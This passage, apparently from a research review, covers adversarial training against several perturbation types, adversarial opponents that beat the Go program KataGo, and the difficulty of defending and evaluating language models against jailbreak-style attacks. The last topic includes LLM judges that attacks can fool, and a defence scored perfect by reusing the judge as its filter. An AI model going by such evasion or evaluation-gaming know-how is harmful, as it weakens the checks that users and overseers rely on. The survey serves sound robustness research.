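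The model is wrong about one remedy, training on FGSM examples. In a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly, so this training would give the full 95% robust accuracy. The linear explanation of 2014, taken strictly, implies the same. Real networks trained this way instead developed curved responses that led FGSM to harmless points. To explain this, we need the degenerate solutions that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017.

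The explanations also differ in what they predicted beforehand. The linear explanation appeared alongside the experiments with noise and ensembles, and its arithmetic implies that noise would fail. The fragile-feature theory came four or five years later, so it fits the 2014 results only in hindsight, although nobody adjusted the model to fit them. It also underestimates how well photographs can be defended, since diffusion purifiers give ordinary classifiers some protection. The data explanation correctly predicted that more images would help, but it doesn't fit the failures on MNIST. General impossibility results explain the least, because they apply to adversarial training as much as to the remedies that failed.

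## Whether robustness carries over to other attacks and to systems in use

Nearly every robust network discussed so far was tested against the same kind of attack it was trained on. Real attackers can also rotate a picture or completely repaint a few pixels. They can attack game-playing programs with moves and language models with words, where limits on pixel changes don't apply.

### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

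Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, half the usual limit. Its accuracy under that attack was 71.0%. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between the L∞ attack and one limited by the L1 norm. It was 8.7% when the choice was between the L∞ attack and rotating the image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 pixels. An undefended network had 5.9% accuracy against rotations and shifts, so L∞ training had given almost no protection from them. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under the L∞ attack.

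Robustness carries over better between some pairs of attacks than others. A network trained against L1 changes kept 53.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between L1 and L∞ changes.

Tramèr and Boneh use the fragile-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues to explain the conflict. In that model, an L∞ attacker can easily override the 10,000 weak features but not the first, stronger one. An L1 attacker can override the first feature more easily, because flipping it takes a total change of only 1, while cancelling the weak features takes a change of 0.03 to each, or 300 in total.

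They prove that no classifier in this model can resist both attackers. Suppose the L∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06, and the L1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. The L1 attacker takes an input with label 1 and reverses its first feature. The L∞ attacker takes an input with label −1 and raises all its weak features by 0.06. The altered inputs follow the same distribution, so any classifier errs at least half the time on average. Real images are less extreme, as the L1-trained network shows, but the proof shows why a feature can be called robust only against a specified attack.

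Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ran a larger test on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained 48 networks and attacked them in eight ways, including elastic warping, simulated fog and snow, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. Their score adds up a network's accuracy at six attack strengths and divides the total by the best accuracy that training on that attack achieved. A score of 100 means the network does as well as the best networks trained on that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks had trained on.

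| Training (budgets on the 0-to-255 scale) | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Average score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, ε = 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

The benefit of adversarial training carries over to some extent, since every version beat ordinary training on the unforeseen attacks. But past a certain strength, more L∞ training made the networks better at resisting L∞ attacks and worse at resisting everything else. A developer who measured only L∞ robustness would have chosen the wrong network. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) similarly reports that training on elastic warping transferred poorly and sometimes reduced robustness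 to other changes.

Kang and colleagues also tested networks that had never trained on attacks. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, modestly raised the average score on the unforeseen attacks, from 13.2 to 23.2, without the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with such gains.

#### Newer networks under four norms

The same imbalance appears in newer networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 robust networks under the L1, L2, L∞ and L0 norms (L0 counts changed values). They used 1,000 images per network and combined several attacks that search for the smallest successful change. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

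| Network | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on L∞, ranked first under L∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-18 trained on L∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-18 trained on L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Trained on L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Trained on L1, L2 and L∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Trained on L0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same research team, which makes them the fairest comparison. Training on L2 instead of L∞ lowered L∞ accuracy by 13 points and raised L1 accuracy by 39. The other networks in the table differ in design and training data, so the table doesn't prove that training on three norms at once is worse than training on L1 alone.

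The training norm also explains only part of how well robustness carries over to other attacks. All ten ImageNet networks were trained against L∞ attacks only, and two of them had nearly the same L∞ accuracy, 45.3% and 46.1%, but scored 8.1% and 36.1% under L1 attacks. Their architectures or training recipes must account for much of that difference, but the study wasn't designed to separate their effects.

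*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences on 180 attacks. When the attacker could choose any of these attacks, no defence did better than random guessing. This is a harsh standard, because the result depends on the strongest attack in the set, and any classifier fails if the permitted change is large enough. But trends in robustness to a single known attack also did not necessarily hold across many attacks.

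### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious response is to train on all the attacks. At each step, Tramèr and Boneh make one adversarial example $x'_k$ with each of $n$ attacks. They then minimise either the worst loss or the average loss:

$$\max_{k} L(\theta,x'_k,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(\theta,x'_k,y).$$

The first version prepares the network for an attacker who picks the most damaging method for each image. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 attacks, compared with 16.4% for a network trained on L∞ alone. Networks trained on a single attack type scored 71.0% against L∞ and 66.2% against L1, so a network that matched each of them against its own attack could have reached at most 66.2%. When the attacker could choose between L∞ changes and rotations, joint training reached 65.7%, about 5 points below the corresponding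 limit.

MNIST was harder. Separate networks resisted each norm well, but a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together had only about 50% accuracy when the attacker could choose among the three. Part of the reason was gradient masking, even though the network had trained on strong many-step attacks. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Like the rounding described earlier, this does stop L∞ attacks. An L1 or L2 attacker can change a few pixels by much more, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD can't find which pixels to change. Attacks that used only the network's predictions found the adversarial examples. MNIST's near-binary digits had made L∞ robustness look easy in earlier experiments and hidden this weakness to other norms.

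Joint training also protects less well against combined attacks than against each attack alone. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a weaker L∞ change, the accuracy of the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes reduced accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

The computation for the attacks grows in proportion to their number. Using three attacks instead of one would raise the earlier estimate for a TRADES training step from 27 forward passes to 69. Kang and colleagues found that joint L∞ and L2 training took twice the computation of L2 training alone but raised the average unforeseen score by only 0.2.

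*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) aims to resist several types of attack without relying on a single set of weights. It trains one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, then optimises a curve of intermediate weights between them. Networks at different points on the curve resist different attacks. The method copies the most sensitive layers from several of these networks and adds a small router that sends each image to one of the copies. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 58.3% on clean images, 28.4% under L1 attacks, 36.5% under L2 and 19.7% under L∞.

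The share of images that survived all three attacks was 2.37 percentage points higher than with the best competing method, but it can't be above 19.7%, the lowest share for any single attack. Training still takes a lot of computation, with 150 passes through the data for each of the two starting networks and another 100 for the curve and the final system. The results also come from AutoAttack, which isn't tailored to the router.

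### Programs that play Go

Board games allow a cleaner test of repeated adversarial training, because a loss is a clear failure, whereas a misclassified image may be unrecognisable, and because playing well doesn't conflict with resisting attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. Researchers had already trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games, although it loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to defend. The opponent could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights or use its gradients.

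KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which this trap was under way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which introduced the attack, reports that KataGo gradually became immune to the original opponent, but that the opponent could win again after further training. The opponent now needed more computation for each gain in win rate, so it remained possible that much more adversarial training would make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

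Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of this training, along with two other defences. In the second defence, KataGo and its opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest opponent. For the third, the team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the convolutional architecture caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The table measures search by the number of continuations the defended program simulated for each move. About 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

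| Defence | Search by the defended program | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training on prepared positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, different opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on prepared positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of repeated training | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, different opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

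None of the three defences withstood newly trained opponents. The opponent that won 91% of its games took only 6% as much computation to train as the program it beat, and the one that won 81% took less than 5%. Most of the new opponents used variations of the ring trap that look similar to people, and a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks. One opponent used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

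The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier opponents. The opponent that won 81% of games when the program searched little won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 continuations per move. Another opponent overcame the extra search, but it needed 26% as much computation as the defender's training. Attacks on the defended program took more computation than before, though still much less than the defence.

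Retraining on fooling images in 2014 had a similar result. In both experiments, the defender easily learned to resist a fixed set of attacks, but a new search still found others, even after fifteen networks on MNIST and nine rounds in Go. The Go result is more worrying in one respect, because the program failed to generalise between versions of a trap that a person can explain to a beginner. However, it doesn't prove that repeated training must fail. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, which limited the number of rounds, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work.

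### Language models

Adversarial training needs a set of possible changes, a budget and a loss, and all three are uncertain for a language model. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't shift a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. There is no natural budget, because any input that produces harmful output may count as an attack, however long or strange it is. There is also no agreed loss function for harm, because harm depends on an answer's content and context, and people disagree about it.

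Developers have found partial substitutes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, sort the existing defences into four kinds:

- training on attacks already known to work;
- adversarial training on the model's internal values;
- separate classifiers that screen inputs or outputs;
- random changes to the input before the model processes it.

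The second kind restores the mathematics of the image case. If $h(x)$ is the list of internal values that a text $x$ produces at some layer, and $g$ is the rest of the model, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the desired response, such as a refusal. Internal values are continuous, so PGD works on them. Szegedy and colleagues did something similar in 2013 when they trained on altered hidden layers. The difficulty is that an attacker controls only the text. Some changes to the internal values may correspond to no possible text, and some texts may move the values further than $\varepsilon$, so robustness inside the model gives no firm guarantee about its inputs.

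As in Go, a system trained on known attacks may face a different one next. Developers of image classifiers can at least generate strong new attacks automatically at every training step. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Developers therefore have no efficient equivalent of PGD for training or testing these models.

#### Why the gains are hard to measure

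An image classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but a language model's answer has to be judged. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that the test wrongly records a success for the defence. A defence can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge. In the extreme case, a developer uses the judge itself as a filter, and the defence gets a perfect score because the filter blocks every answer the judge would count as a successful attack.

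It is equally hard to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single test set measures this loss in the way that accuracy on clean images does for image classifiers. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

Reported gains in robustness deserve the same suspicion as the static tests of 2014. Talluri cites a defended language model against which a stronger attack raised the success rate from 2% to 50%. A developer who had tested only the weaker attack would have thought the problem nearly solved.

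Rando and colleagues also describe opposing views. Preventing one kind of behaviour everywhere might be conceptually easier than classifying every image correctly, since the model can refuse in uncertain cases. Several imperfect layers of defence might also reduce the risk enough in practice, even if none is guaranteed to work. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second depends on how often the layers fail together, and an attacker will look for inputs that defeat them all. Rando and colleagues recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems alongside real attacks, because only the smaller problems let progress be measured exactly.

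### Attackers outside the laboratory

Evidence from practice suggests that gradient-based pixel changes are a small part of the problem. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues used three real-world case studies to argue that attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and found that researchers often assume attackers have information that they seldom get in practice.

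Online advertising comes closer to the laboratory problem. Kang and colleagues mention advertisers who alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. These attacks keep changing, which a benchmark with a fixed attack and budget doesn't capture.

KataGo is one of the few publicly documented cases of adversarial training in a system people use. Its developer kept the share of special training positions small to preserve the program's normal strength. Online players then found new versions of the trap without using gradients, since knowing the idea and having some skill at Go was enough. He added those versions to the training too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

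Such records can show which attacks occur, but not how well a defence works. Companies notice only some attacks and publish fewer, and a company that adopts adversarial training and then reports no incidents may never have been a target. To measure a defence's effect, researchers would need comparable systems with and without it, facing similar attackers. Talluri reviewed nine works on evaluation and found no field study of incidents among them, and no study of how practitioners interpret robustness reports.

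Laboratory tests have controls that field reports lack, but their attackers can be stronger or weaker than real ones. A white-box attacker has access that few outsiders get to a commercial system, but must keep within a limit on pixel changes that real attackers can ignore. Expert knowledge may also transfer poorly from exercises to working code. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri reviews, the best AI agent broke 75% of simplified defences written as exercises but only 13% of real research defences. Those figures are too old to describe current agents, but the gap is a reason not to judge the threat to a real system by success on an exercise.
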